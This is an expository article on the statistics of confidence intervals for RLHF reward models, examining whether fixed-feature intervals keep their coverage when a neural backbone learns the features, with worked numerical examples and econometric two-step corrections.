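# Do confidence intervals for reward models hold when the features are learned?

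## What does a confidence interval for a reward claim?

A reward model is a neural network, trained on human or AI preferences, that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on people's judgments, then adjust a large language model so that its responses score higher. They also use the scores to choose among finished responses, as in best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. The judgments are limited in number and people disagree with one another, so every score is an estimate. Researchers have therefore begun to attach intervals to the scores to show how uncertain each one is.

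Annotators see several responses to the same prompt and state which they prefer, but nobody observes the reward itself. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built this way, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

### From comparisons to a score

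The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward. The difference in reward between two responses is the log odds that the first is preferred to the second, so a difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and 2 means 88%.

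The network first turns the prompt and response into a vector of numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$. A final layer, the reward head, then computes the score as a weighted sum of the features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Everything below the head is the backbone. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common design as a language model with a small linear head, whose input is the model's internal state at the last token of the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists feature vector lengths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

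With a linear score, the Bradley–Terry probability is $\sigma(\theta^\top[\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')])$. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that this is a logistic regression on feature differences. If the features are taken as given, the standard theory of confidence intervals for logistic regression applies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the idea of predicting ability from features to work by Springall in 1973. The same paper warns that the classical results do not transfer directly, because one network has to score all prompt-response pairs.

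### Why a single score has no natural zero

Preferences identify rewards only up to a constant, which can in principle differ from prompt to prompt. If we add 100 to the reward of every response to a cooking prompt and subtract 3 from the reward of every response to a legal prompt, no preference probability changes, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt and the constant cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

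A single score therefore needs a chosen zero point. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of a fixed set of items to sum to zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that responses written by their labelers scored zero on average. Under that convention, a score of 1 means one unit above the average for those responses, so it is a difference from a reference. But one shift for the whole model does not set the separate constant for each prompt. Comparing a cocktail recipe's score with a film review's score assumes that one set of weights serves both. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly notes that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

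Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward, which can make an interval for a single response's score uninformative. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives information about the second weight but none about the first. The width of an interval there is proportional to $\sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}u}$, where $u$ is the feature vector of interest, $\Sigma$ summarises the feature differences in the data, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the square root is about 10 for either response alone and about 1 for the difference between them. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.0001 raises the figure for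 a single response to 100 but leaves the figure for the difference at about 1, so the width of the single-response interval depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of $\lambda$.

Both scores in this example are very uncertain because of the same weight, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared error. Combining two single-score intervals into an interval for the difference ignores this cancellation. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the correct width is 1, but adding the variances gives about 14 and adding the widths gives 20.

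Published methods include both adding the variances of the two rewards and adding the widths of their intervals. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, add the variances, arguing that the two responses are independent because they come from different language models. That argument looks mistaken, because the responses are fixed when the reward model scores them and the estimation error is in the weights, which both scores share. The resulting interval is too wide when the two errors are positively correlated and too narrow when they are negatively correlated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, in effect adds the widths, because its upper bound on a preference probability combines the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other.

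Two worked examples from Liu, Lu and Sun suggest that this matters in practice. Two film reviews score 0.494 and 0.472, and the 95% interval for their difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. Two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe score 1.445 and −0.101, with an interval from 0.384 to 2.708. The prompts are unrelated, yet both intervals extend 1.16 on either side of the estimate. We would expect this if most of the width came from a component that all the feature vectors share, which a proper difference would cancel, but two examples are too few to confirm that explanation.

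### Four things an interval might be about

The target of a confidence interval is the quantity it is meant to contain. At least four targets are in use for reward models, and an interval that works for one can fail for another.

The true reward of one response, $r(x,y)$, is the most common target and the hardest to define, for the reasons just given. Liu, Lu and Sun make it well defined by assuming that feature differences vary in every direction, which rules out the example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The reward is then zero where the feature vector is zero, but that point has no particular meaning for someone reading the score.

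The reward difference between two responses to the same prompt doesn't depend on where zero is set. But interpreting it requires the Bradley–Terry formula to be at least approximately right, because the formula gives the difference its units.

Under Bradley–Terry, a preference probability is the reward difference passed through $\sigma$, so applying $\sigma$ to the ends of the interval for the difference gives the interval for the probability. The film-review interval becomes 24% to 77%, and the cocktail interval 59% to 94%. These figures are for an annotator of standard reliability. Liu, Lu and Sun let reliability vary with age, education and other traits, which scales the difference before the conversion. A preference probability is the share of annotators who would pick $y$, so unlike a reward, it exists whether or not Bradley–Terry holds, and anyone can check it by collecting more labels.

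A developer asking whether one language model beats another usually wants an average over prompts. The uncertainty of that average does not follow from the intervals for single prompts, because all the scores use the same estimated weights. An error in those weights can shift every score in the same direction, and adding prompts will not remove it, though errors that differ in direction across prompts partly cancel. Zhu and colleagues handle this correctly by averaging the features over prompts first and then computing the uncertainty for that average. In a demonstration on 805 prompts, Liu, Lu and Sun counted a win for a language model when the interval for the difference lay above zero, a loss when it lay below, and half a win otherwise. The model zephyr-7b-beta scored 50.373% against dolly-v2-7b, or six more wins than losses, but that percentage has no interval.

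### Coverage, calibration and two sources of doubt

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure used to compute it. If we collected new preference data many times and computed the interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true reward. The share that do is called the coverage. Measuring it requires knowing the true reward, which in practice means using simulated data. Liu, Lu and Sun invented a reward with three features and known weights, generated data from it, and computed intervals for the rewards of four responses. With 200 comparisons, coverage ranged from 91.7% to 94.3%. With 600, it was within half a percentage point of 95% for all four. The procedure was given the exact features, so the simulation tests only how it handles the reward head. No equivalent test exists for their film reviews, because nobody knows the true reward.

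A 95% credible interval, by contrast, contains the target with 95% probability, given a prior belief about the weights and a model of the data. Credible and confidence intervals often agree in large samples and simple models, but they are not guaranteed to. The two terms are used loosely in the literature. For one method, *RewardUQ* multiplies the spread of a Bayesian posterior by a scaling factor and calls the result a confidence interval, without stating what coverage level the factor corresponds to.

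A prediction interval concerns the next observation, such as the next annotator's choice. It is not very informative when there are only two possible choices. If 60% of annotators prefer $y$, a 95% prediction set has to include both responses, even if we know the 60% exactly.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives one response in a pair a 70% chance of being preferred, the label should favour that response in about 70% of such pairs. Calibration is much easier to check than coverage because it needs only labels. *RewardUQ* groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. For bounds, it penalises a bin only when the average lower bound is above the observed frequency or the average upper bound is below it. Each pair is counted twice, once in each order, since a 70% preference for $y$ is a 30%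 preference for $y'$.

Good calibration does not imply good coverage. For example, a model could assign a probability of 50% to every pair, with bounds of zero width. Each pair appears in both orders, so the observed frequency is exactly 50% and both calibration errors are zero. But the corresponding interval for the reward difference contains only 0, so it misses the true difference whenever two responses differ in quality. Very wide bounds also pass the test for bounds, because they contain almost any observed frequency.

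An interval may express two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from limited data and shrinks as labels accumulate, and the other comes from noise in the labels and remains. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same preference probability and labelers chose independently, that probability would be near 84%. With unlimited data, the interval for the probability would shrink to a point there, but about one label in six would still favor the other response. *RewardUQ* adopts the common assumption that the reward is a fixed function and all the noise is in the labels, so an interval for the reward expresses only the uncertainty from limited data. Some other methods model the reward itself as noisy, so a wide spread may just mean that people disagree.

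Counting comparisons overstates the amount of data, because the 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine responses are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues found them so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass.

### Where the features come from

The analysis so far takes the feature vector as given. Whether that is reasonable depends on what would change if someone collected the preferences again, and there are three common cases.

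In the simplest case, the features come from a frozen pretrained language model. Liu, Lu and Sun removed the last layer of OPT-1.3B and used the resulting 2,048 numbers as features for 42,306 comparisons, a fifth of which they set aside for tuning. Theoretical work tends to assume this case. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, describes its features as coming from "a fixed encoder". Collecting new annotations would not change these features, but they may still be poor, meaning that no weighted sum of them equals the true reward.

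More often, developers fine-tune the backbone on the same preferences that train the head. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) does it by training the head together with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the backbone. A new set of annotations would then change the features as well as the head. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features can change during reward training, and say they hold the features fixed for simplicity.

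The last possibility is a backbone already trained as a reward model on other preferences. *RewardUQ* uses backbones from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which were trained on about 26 million preference pairs, and fits new heads on datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. Methods that keep the backbone fixed did significantly better with these than with generic Qwen3 language models. If the old and new preferences do not overlap, repeating the new annotation would not change the features, but repeating the old annotation would, since the labels on those 26 million pairs were noisy too.

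Many methods compute a fixed-feature interval, meaning one that accounts for uncertainty in the reward head but treats the features as known. The central question is whether a 95% fixed-feature interval contains its target 95% of the time when a neural network learned the features from data. The answer may depend on which of the four targets the interval is for, where the features came from, and whether the responses resemble those in the training data, differ from them, or were selected for their high scores.

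## How is the interval computed when the features are treated as known?

If the features are known, the weights in the reward head are the only unknowns, and the interval follows from the standard theory of logistic regression. For comparison $i$ in the training data, let $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')$ be the difference between the two feature vectors. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that $c_i = 1$ is $p_i = \sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$. Maximum likelihood picks the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable, which means solving

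$$\sum_i (c_i - p_i)\, z_i = 0.$$

The precision of $\hat\theta$ depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. That curvature is the Fisher information,

$$J = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

The matrix $z_i z_i^\top$ records the direction in which the two responses differ, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the weight of the comparison. The weight is highest, at 0.25, when annotators are evenly split, and falls to about 0.10 when 88% of them agree and 0.01 when 99% do. Comparisons on which annotators mostly agree therefore add little information, and a direction in which no training pair differs gets no information. Liu, Shi and Sun use the same expression to decide which comparisons are worth paying annotators for.

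Near the true weights $\theta^\star$, a linear approximation gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta^\star \approx J^{-1}\sum_i (c_i - p_i)\, z_i.$$

The sum adds up many small independent errors, so it is approximately normal. Its covariance is $J$, because each $c_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The covariance of $\hat\theta$ is then $J^{-1} J J^{-1} = J^{-1}$, or $V$ for short. For a new pair of responses with feature difference $z$, the 95% interval for the reward difference is

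$$z^\top\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{z^\top V z}.$$

This argument holds if the $z_i$ contain no error, the comparisons are independent, and the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct. If either of the last two conditions fails, the middle $J$ must be replaced by $K$, the actual covariance of the sum, which gives the sandwich formula, $J^{-1}KJ^{-1}$. Errors in the features need a further correction.

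Suppose there are two features and $V$ is diagonal with entries 0.04 and 0.16. About 125 comparisons would give this matrix if every weight were 0.2 and the two feature differences were uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 0.25. A new pair has $z = (1, 0.5)$ and an estimated reward difference of 0.7. The variance is $1^2 \times 0.04 + 0.5^2 \times 0.16 = 0.08$, so the standard error is 0.283 and the interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.25, which corresponds to a preference probability of 54% to 78%. Four times as many comparisons of the same kind would halve the standard error. The formula has no term for error in the backbone's estimate of $z$.

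### Allowing for unreliable annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun extend this calculation to annotators who differ in reliability. Their first assumption is that the reward is linear in "a known feature mapping", with a number of features that stays fixed as the data grow. They then multiply the reward difference by a reliability score $s(a)$, where $a$ stands for the annotator's traits:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, a) = \sigma\big(s(a)\,\theta^\top z\big), \qquad s(a) = \psi_0(a) + \gamma^\top\psi(a).$$

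An annotator with $s(a) = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative score tends to pick the worse response. The functions $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known, and $\gamma$ is a second set of weights to estimate. The term $\psi_0$ has no free coefficient, which fixes the scale of $s$ and $\theta$. Otherwise, doubling $s$ and halving $\theta$ would leave every probability unchanged.

Because $\theta$ and $\gamma$ multiply each other, the likelihood may have several peaks. The proposed algorithm alternates small steps in $\theta$ and $\gamma$. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that if the algorithm starts close enough to the true values, the squared error shrinks geometrically towards a floor proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If the number of steps also grows fast enough with $n$, the final estimates have the same normal distribution as the maximum likelihood estimates.

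Estimating $\gamma$ from the same comparisons uses up some of the information about $\theta$. Splitting the Fisher information into blocks for the two sets of weights, the information left for the reward head is

$$\tilde J = J_{\theta\theta} - J_{\theta\gamma}J_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}J_{\gamma\theta}.$$

If there is one weight of each kind, with $J_{\theta\theta} = J_{\gamma\gamma} = 100$ and $J_{\theta\gamma} = 50$, the information falls from 100 to 75 and the standard error rises from 0.100 to 0.115. The interval for a reward uses $\tilde J^{-1}$ in place of $V$.

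The theorem's conditions allow only a much smaller correction than in this example. One condition bounds $J_{\theta\gamma}$ from above. Together with the paper's other bounds, this implies that the correction adds less than 3% to the variance, or about 1.5% to the width of the interval. The interval therefore accounts for error in one estimated component of the model, but not for error in the features.

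### What the simulations tested

In the simulations by Liu, Lu and Sun, each prompt is a single number $s$ and each response a single number $a$, all drawn from normal distributions. The features are $s^2a$, $a^2s$ and $as$, with true weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3.

Average coverage for the weights was 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. Coverage for the rewards was near 95% only with 600. With 400, it was about 92% for all four rewards, which is a little surprising because the estimator had the exact features and the correct model. The intervals were wide even with 600 comparisons. One response had a true reward of 0.177 and an average interval length of 0.417, so a typical interval would have included zero.

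### Why they cannot validate the application

The real data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each one on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Liu, Lu and Sun kept the opening turns and paired the responses, treating the higher-rated one in each pair as preferred. This gave 42,306 comparisons, and they used about 33,800 of them to train the model on the 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B.

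The simulated reward is a weighted sum of the three features by construction. Nobody knows whether the reward behind the PRISM ratings is a weighted sum of the 2,048 OPT features. If it is not, there is no true $\theta^\star$, and the interval can only cover the best linear approximation to the reward, sometimes called the projection target. Covering this approximation is a weaker result than covering the reward.

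The number of features matters too. The simulations had between 67 and 200 comparisons per feature, while the application has about 17. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) showed that the common rule of thumb of ten observations per variable, which the application meets, is unreliable when the number of features $p$ is large. They cite an earlier result that the usual normal approximation holds if $p^2/n$ tends to zero. This ratio is at most 0.045 in the simulations and about 124 in the application.

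In one experiment with 4,000 observations and 800 features, the standard deviation of an estimated weight was 4.75, but classical theory predicts 2.66. A test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so 10.8% of the time. Estimated weights were also too large, by about 50% in a similar experiment and by 17% when there were a tenth as many features as observations. Weights that are too large push predicted preference probabilities towards 0 and 1.

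The ratio in the application is about 0.06, so the distortion should be milder, though it also depends on how predictable the choices are. Sur and Candès studied independent features, whereas features from a language model are correlated. Correlation alone does not reduce the distortion, because maximum likelihood gives the same fitted probabilities after any invertible linear change of features. Early stopping might reduce it, because it tends to keep weights small. Training in the application ran for 20 passes, a number chosen on held-out data, and may not have reached the maximum of the likelihood. However, stopping early also introduces bias, and the normal theory applies only if the optimisation error is negligible.

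The PRISM comparisons are also not independent. Four ratings yield six pairs, and if a participant rates A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. The 42,306 pairs come from at most 8,011 conversations, or roughly five pairs per conversation. Zhu and colleagues derive the correct variance for rankings split into pairs, a sandwich formula that sums the errors within each ranking before computing their covariance. If four responses are equally good and the annotator ranks them at random, the correct variance is 5/3 of the variance computed by treating the six pairs as independent, and a nominal 95% interval that assumes independence covers the true value only about 87% of the time. For rankings of nine responses, the longest in the InstructGPT data, the factor is 10/3 and coverage falls to about 72%.

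Participants also contributed an average of about 28 pairs each, over several conversations. When Kirk and colleagues regressed conversation topics on demographic traits, they clustered their standard errors by participant to allow for similarity between one person's conversations. Liu, Lu and Sun instead use the formula for independent comparisons.

The intervals for the reliability weights look too narrow. The weight for male annotators is 0.053, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.057. Information about reliability grows with the square of the reward difference, so even with independent pairs, an interval this narrow would need typical reward differences of at least 5 in the training data. Differences that large seem unlikely, given that the scores differ by 0.02 in the film-review example and 1.55 in the cocktail example.

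The length of the film reviews in those examples is another problem, since they run to well over 100 words. *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the same dataset, notes that the models in PRISM were instructed to keep their responses under 50 words. The interval for a long review is valid only if the linear reward fitted to short answers also holds for long ones.

### Testing a difference between two responses

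To compare two responses, Liu, Lu and Sun compute the variance of each reward and add the two. Writing $\phi$ and $\phi'$ for the two feature vectors, the variance of the difference is

$$(\phi-\phi')^\top V(\phi-\phi') = \phi^\top V\phi + \phi'^\top V\phi' - 2\,\phi^\top V\phi'.$$

Their test omits the last term, which carries the error that the two scores share.

Because of this omission, subtracting the same vector from every feature vector changes the interval. It should not, since the subtraction changes no reward difference or preference probability. The rows below use the earlier example, with an estimated difference of 0.7 and the same $V$. The two responses have features (2, 1.5) and (1, 1), and the rows differ only in the vector subtracted from both.

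| Features of the two responses | Correct variance | Correct interval | Sum of variances | Interval from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) and (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.15 to 1.25 | 0.72 | −0.96 to 2.36 |
| (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) | 0.08 | 0.15 to 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.15 to 1.25 |
| (0.5, 0.25) and (−0.5, −0.25) | 0.08 | 0.15 to 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.31 to 1.09 |

The added-variance interval can be too narrow, exactly right, or three or more times too wide, without limit, depending on an arbitrary choice of origin for the features. The summed variance is never less than half the correct variance, so coverage cannot fall below about 83% if everything else in the model is right.

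Overly wide intervals produce too many ties, and each extra tie pulls a win rate towards 50%. The 50.373% win rate reported for zephyr-7b-beta against dolly-v2-7b may therefore reflect the test more than the relative quality of the two models. The simulations would not have exposed this problem, because they cover weights and single rewards but not differences between rewards.

For responses that are not independent, Liu, Lu and Sun use the square of the sum of the two standard errors as an upper bound on the variance. In the first row of the table, this gives an interval from −1.59 to 2.99. The bound is safe but unnecessary, because anyone who has $V$ can compute the exact variance directly from the feature difference.

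### The case for treating features as known

Zhu and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the features are known. They defined the reward as linear in a "known and fixed" feature function and suggested using a pretrained model without its last layer as that function. Liu, Lu and Sun cite them for this assumption and call it standard.

Zhu and colleagues put a different kind of bound on the head. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

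$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is an upper limit on the length of $\theta$, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$. The bound holds at any sample size, whereas the normal interval is a large-sample approximation. But the constant $C$ is unspecified, so the formula doesn't give a numerical 95% interval. The bound is also likely to be loose, because $1/\kappa$ is about 150 if reward differences can reach 5.

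The bound covers every possible response at once, while the normal interval covers one response or pair fixed in advance. This makes the bound much wider when there are many features. Under the normal approximation, a region that contains all 2,048 weights with 95% probability extends about 46 standard errors in any given direction, compared with 1.96 for a single interval.

One reason to treat the features as known is that it makes the interval practical to compute. With fixed features and equally reliable annotators, the negative log-likelihood is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The matrix $V$ for 2,048 features has about 4 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The corresponding matrix for all 1.3 billion parameters of OPT-1.3B would have more than $10^{18}$ entries. Many settings of those parameters also compute the same function, so there is no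 unique true value for the estimates to converge to.

Treating the features as known also has a statistical justification, which seems strong for a frozen pretrained backbone because new annotations would not change the features. A fixed-feature interval can then have correct coverage for the projection target, even if the features are poor, provided that the sandwich formula handles dependence and there are enough comparisons per feature. The interval does not measure the distance between the projection target and the true reward.

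The argument is also reasonable when the backbone learned from many more preferences than the head. The reused Skywork backbones learned from roughly 100 to 400 times as many. Variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so if the errors per comparison are of similar size in both stages, error in the features would add about 1% or less to the variance of a reward difference. That condition may not hold, because a backbone has far more parameters than a head and the earlier annotators may have valued different things. A large amount of pretraining text is weaker support for the argument. It makes features stable, but a feature that helps predict the next word need not track what annotators prefer.

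Neither version of the argument covers the more common case, where the backbone is fine-tuned on the same comparisons as the head. Zhu and colleagues list valid confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open question in their conclusion.

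## What happens to the interval when the features were themselves estimated?

Economists faced a version of this problem before reward models existed. They sometimes want to include a variable in a regression that nobody observes, such as the inflation rate people expect. A common solution is to predict inflation from past data in a first regression, then use the predictions as an explanatory variable, called a generated regressor, in a second. In 1984, Adrian Pagan worked out how this affects the second regression's standard errors. Much of his analysis carries over to reward models, whose features are also estimated in an earlier step.

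### Why the usual standard errors are too small

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, give a compact version of Pagan's model. In slightly different notation,

$$Y_i = \beta m_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_i = m_i + u_i, \qquad m_i = \gamma^\top s_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is expected inflation, $x_i$ is actual inflation, $s_i$ is the past data and $u_i$ is the surprise. The first regression estimates $\gamma$ and produces a prediction $\hat m_i$. The second regresses $Y_i$ on $\hat m_i$. If $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are independent, then in large samples

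$$\hat\beta - \beta \approx \frac{\sum_i m_i(\varepsilon_i - \beta u_i)}{\sum_i m_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_u^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}.$$

The usual formula leaves out $\beta^2\sigma_u^2$. More data will not fix this, because both parts of the variance shrink at the same rate. If $\beta = 1$ and the two error variances are equal, the true variance is twice the reported one, and a nominal 95% interval covers $\beta$ about 83% of the time.

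The missing term is zero when $\beta = 0$, so the ordinary test of whether the generated regressor has any effect is valid. This is Pagan's exception. Dufour and Jasiak (2001), in *Finite Sample Limited Information Inference Methods for Structural Equations*, show that the test is exact in samples of any size if the errors are normal and the errors in the two steps are independent. The exception does not cover tests of other values of $\beta$, so it does not give a valid confidence interval.

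The exception is of limited use for reward models because it covers only the hypothesis that every weight in the reward head is zero, meaning that the features carry no information about preferences. Developers more often want to know whether two responses are equally good. Two responses can have the same reward even when the weights are not zero, and error in the features still matters in that case.

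Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, generalised the correction to other pairs of models. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the covariance matrices that the two steps report separately. The corrected matrix for the second step is

$$V_2 + V_2\left(C V_1 C^\top - R V_1 C^\top - C V_1 R^\top\right)V_2.$$

The matrix $C$ measures how strongly the first-step parameters affect the fit of the second step, and $R$ measures how closely the errors in the two steps are related. If the steps use independent data, $R$ is approximately zero and the correction can only add variance. If they share data, the terms in $R$ can have either sign, so ignoring the first step can make standard errors too large or too small. In two examples from the empirical literature, Murphy and Topel found that the correction had a major effect on hypothesis tests. Hoffman (1987), in *Two-Step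 Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation*, complained that researchers often still treated generated regressors as ordinary ones.

According to the econometrics chapter *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a first estimation step affects the variance of the second only if a wrong answer in the first would lead to a wrong answer in the second. Estimating the weights in weighted least squares doesn't affect the variance, because poorly chosen weights still leave the estimate centred on the truth in large samples. Learning the features of a reward model generally does, since a backbone that learned the wrong features would give the wrong rewards.

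### The joint variance for a reward model

*Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* derives two-step variances by stacking the equations for both steps into one system and inverting the resulting matrix in blocks. The same algebra works for a reward model that learns its head and backbone together.

Let $w$ be the weights in the reward head (previously $\theta$) and $g$ the parameters of the backbone, so that the reward is $w^\top\phi_g(x,y)$. Let $H$ be the expected Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log-likelihood, with blocks $H_{ww}$, $H_{wg}$, $H_{gw}$ and $H_{gg}$. Suppose for now that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that exactly one setting of the network's parameters gives the true reward, and that comparisons far outnumber parameters. Then $H^{-1}$ is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimates of $w$ and $g$ together.

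A fixed-feature interval uses $H_{ww}^{-1}$, which is the matrix $V$ of the previous section. When $g$ is also unknown, the covariance of the head weights is instead

$$\left(H_{ww} - H_{wg}H_{gg}^{-1}H_{gw}\right)^{-1}.$$

This is never smaller than $H_{ww}^{-1}$, and equals it only if $H_{wg} = 0$. Liu, Lu and Sun's adjustment for annotator reliability has the same form.

Correcting the head is not enough, because a change in $g$ also changes the features of the responses being compared. Let $z$ be the feature difference for a new pair and $a$ the vector of derivatives of $w^\top z$ with respect to $g$, holding $w$ fixed. If $g$ moves and the head is then refitted, the reward difference changes at the rate

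$$c = a - H_{gw}H_{ww}^{-1}z.$$

The first part is the direct effect of the new features, and the second is the response of the refitted head. Combining them gives the variance of the estimated reward difference:

$$z^\top H_{ww}^{-1}z + c^\top V_g\, c, \qquad V_g = \left(H_{gg} - H_{gw}H_{ww}^{-1}H_{wg}\right)^{-1}.$$

The fixed-feature interval uses only the first term. The second term cannot be negative, so under these assumptions a fixed-feature interval is never too wide. The formula also holds when the backbone is trained on an independent dataset, with $V_g$ taken from that dataset.

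An example with one head parameter and one feature parameter shows why the calculation needs both effects. Let $H_{ww} = H_{gg} = 100$, $H_{wg} = 50$ and $z = 1$. The fixed-feature variance is 0.0100, and correcting the head alone raises it to 0.0133. If $a = 0.5$, the refitted head exactly cancels the change in the features, and the correct variance is again 0.0100. If $a = -0.5$, the two effects reinforce each other, and the correct variance is 0.0233. Correcting only the head therefore overstates the variance in the first case and understates it in the second.

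The vector $c$ is the residual for the new pair from a weighted regression of $a$ on $z$ across the training pairs. The missing variance is therefore small where reweighting the existing features can approximate the effect of a change in the backbone, and large elsewhere. It seems more likely to be large for unfamiliar responses, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

The average size of the missing term depends on how many directions in the backbone the data determine. Suppose there are $k$ of these, and the head has $d$ weights. The fixed-feature variance, averaged over the training pairs with weights $p_i(1-p_i)$, is $d/\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, and the joint variance is $(d+k)/\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. The average variance therefore doubles when $k = d$. For a pair whose joint variance is twice the reported variance, the coverage of a 95% interval falls to 83%.

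### Why this formula breaks down in neural networks

The formula requires an invertible Hessian, and neural networks rarely have one. Each comparison adds one direction to the expected Hessian, so the roughly 33,800 training comparisons in Liu, Lu and Sun's application could determine at most 33,800 directions. If they had fine-tuned all 1.3 billion parameters of OPT-1.3B, nearly every direction would have been flat, meaning a small step along it would not change the fitted preferences.

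Some flat directions are harmless. Many language models end in a layer that multiplies each feature by a trained scale, and doubling that scale while halving the corresponding head weight changes no score. Hidden units can also swap places. Two training runs may then produce equivalent features in a different order or mixture, so it makes no sense to ask how much "feature 17" varied between them. Similarly, Bai and Ng's estimated factors are determined only up to an invertible transformation, so they compare the estimated coefficients with a correspondingly transformed version of the true ones. For a reward model, it is simpler to compute intervals for reward differences, which these changes do not affect, than for individual weights. A generalised inverse of $H$ then gives the right variance.

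Other flat directions leave every training comparison unchanged but alter the reward of a new response. The data don't determine where the parameters lie along these directions, so the standard error of that reward should be infinite. Adding a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ makes the interval finite, but its width then depends on $\lambda$, as in the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0).

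Dufour and Jasiak emphasise the general result that when the data may fail to identify a parameter, a valid confidence set for it must be infinitely long with positive probability. An estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is practically always finite, so its worst-case coverage is zero. A limit on the size of rewards, like the one Zhu and colleagues impose, would avoid this problem, but the assumed limit would then determine the interval wherever the comparisons are uninformative.

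The normal approximation can also fail near a flat direction. If the head gives a feature a weight of zero, the backbone parameters that affect only that feature do not change the reward, so they cannot be estimated from the comparisons. If the weight is small but not zero, the likelihood may be far from the bell shape that the Hessian implies.

### What this does to the 0.7 reward difference

In the previous section's example, the estimated reward difference was 0.7, with a variance of 0.08 and a 95% interval from 0.15 to 1.25. Suppose the missing term $c^\top V_g c$ is 0.09. Then if we redrew the backbone's training data and refitted the head each time, the change in the backbone would typically move the difference by about 0.3.

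The total variance is 0.17, so the standard error rises from 0.283 to 0.412 and the interval becomes about −0.11 to 1.51. As a preference probability, the interval widens from 54–78% to 47–82%. This range includes 50%, so we can no longer tell which response is better. The original interval, which extends 0.554 on either side of its centre, covers the true difference about 82% of the time.

Collecting more data lowers coverage unless it also improves the backbone. If the backbone and the head both get four times as many comparisons, each variance falls by a factor of four and coverage stays at 82%. If only the head gets them, the reported variance falls to 0.02 but the true variance is 0.11, and coverage drops to about 60%.

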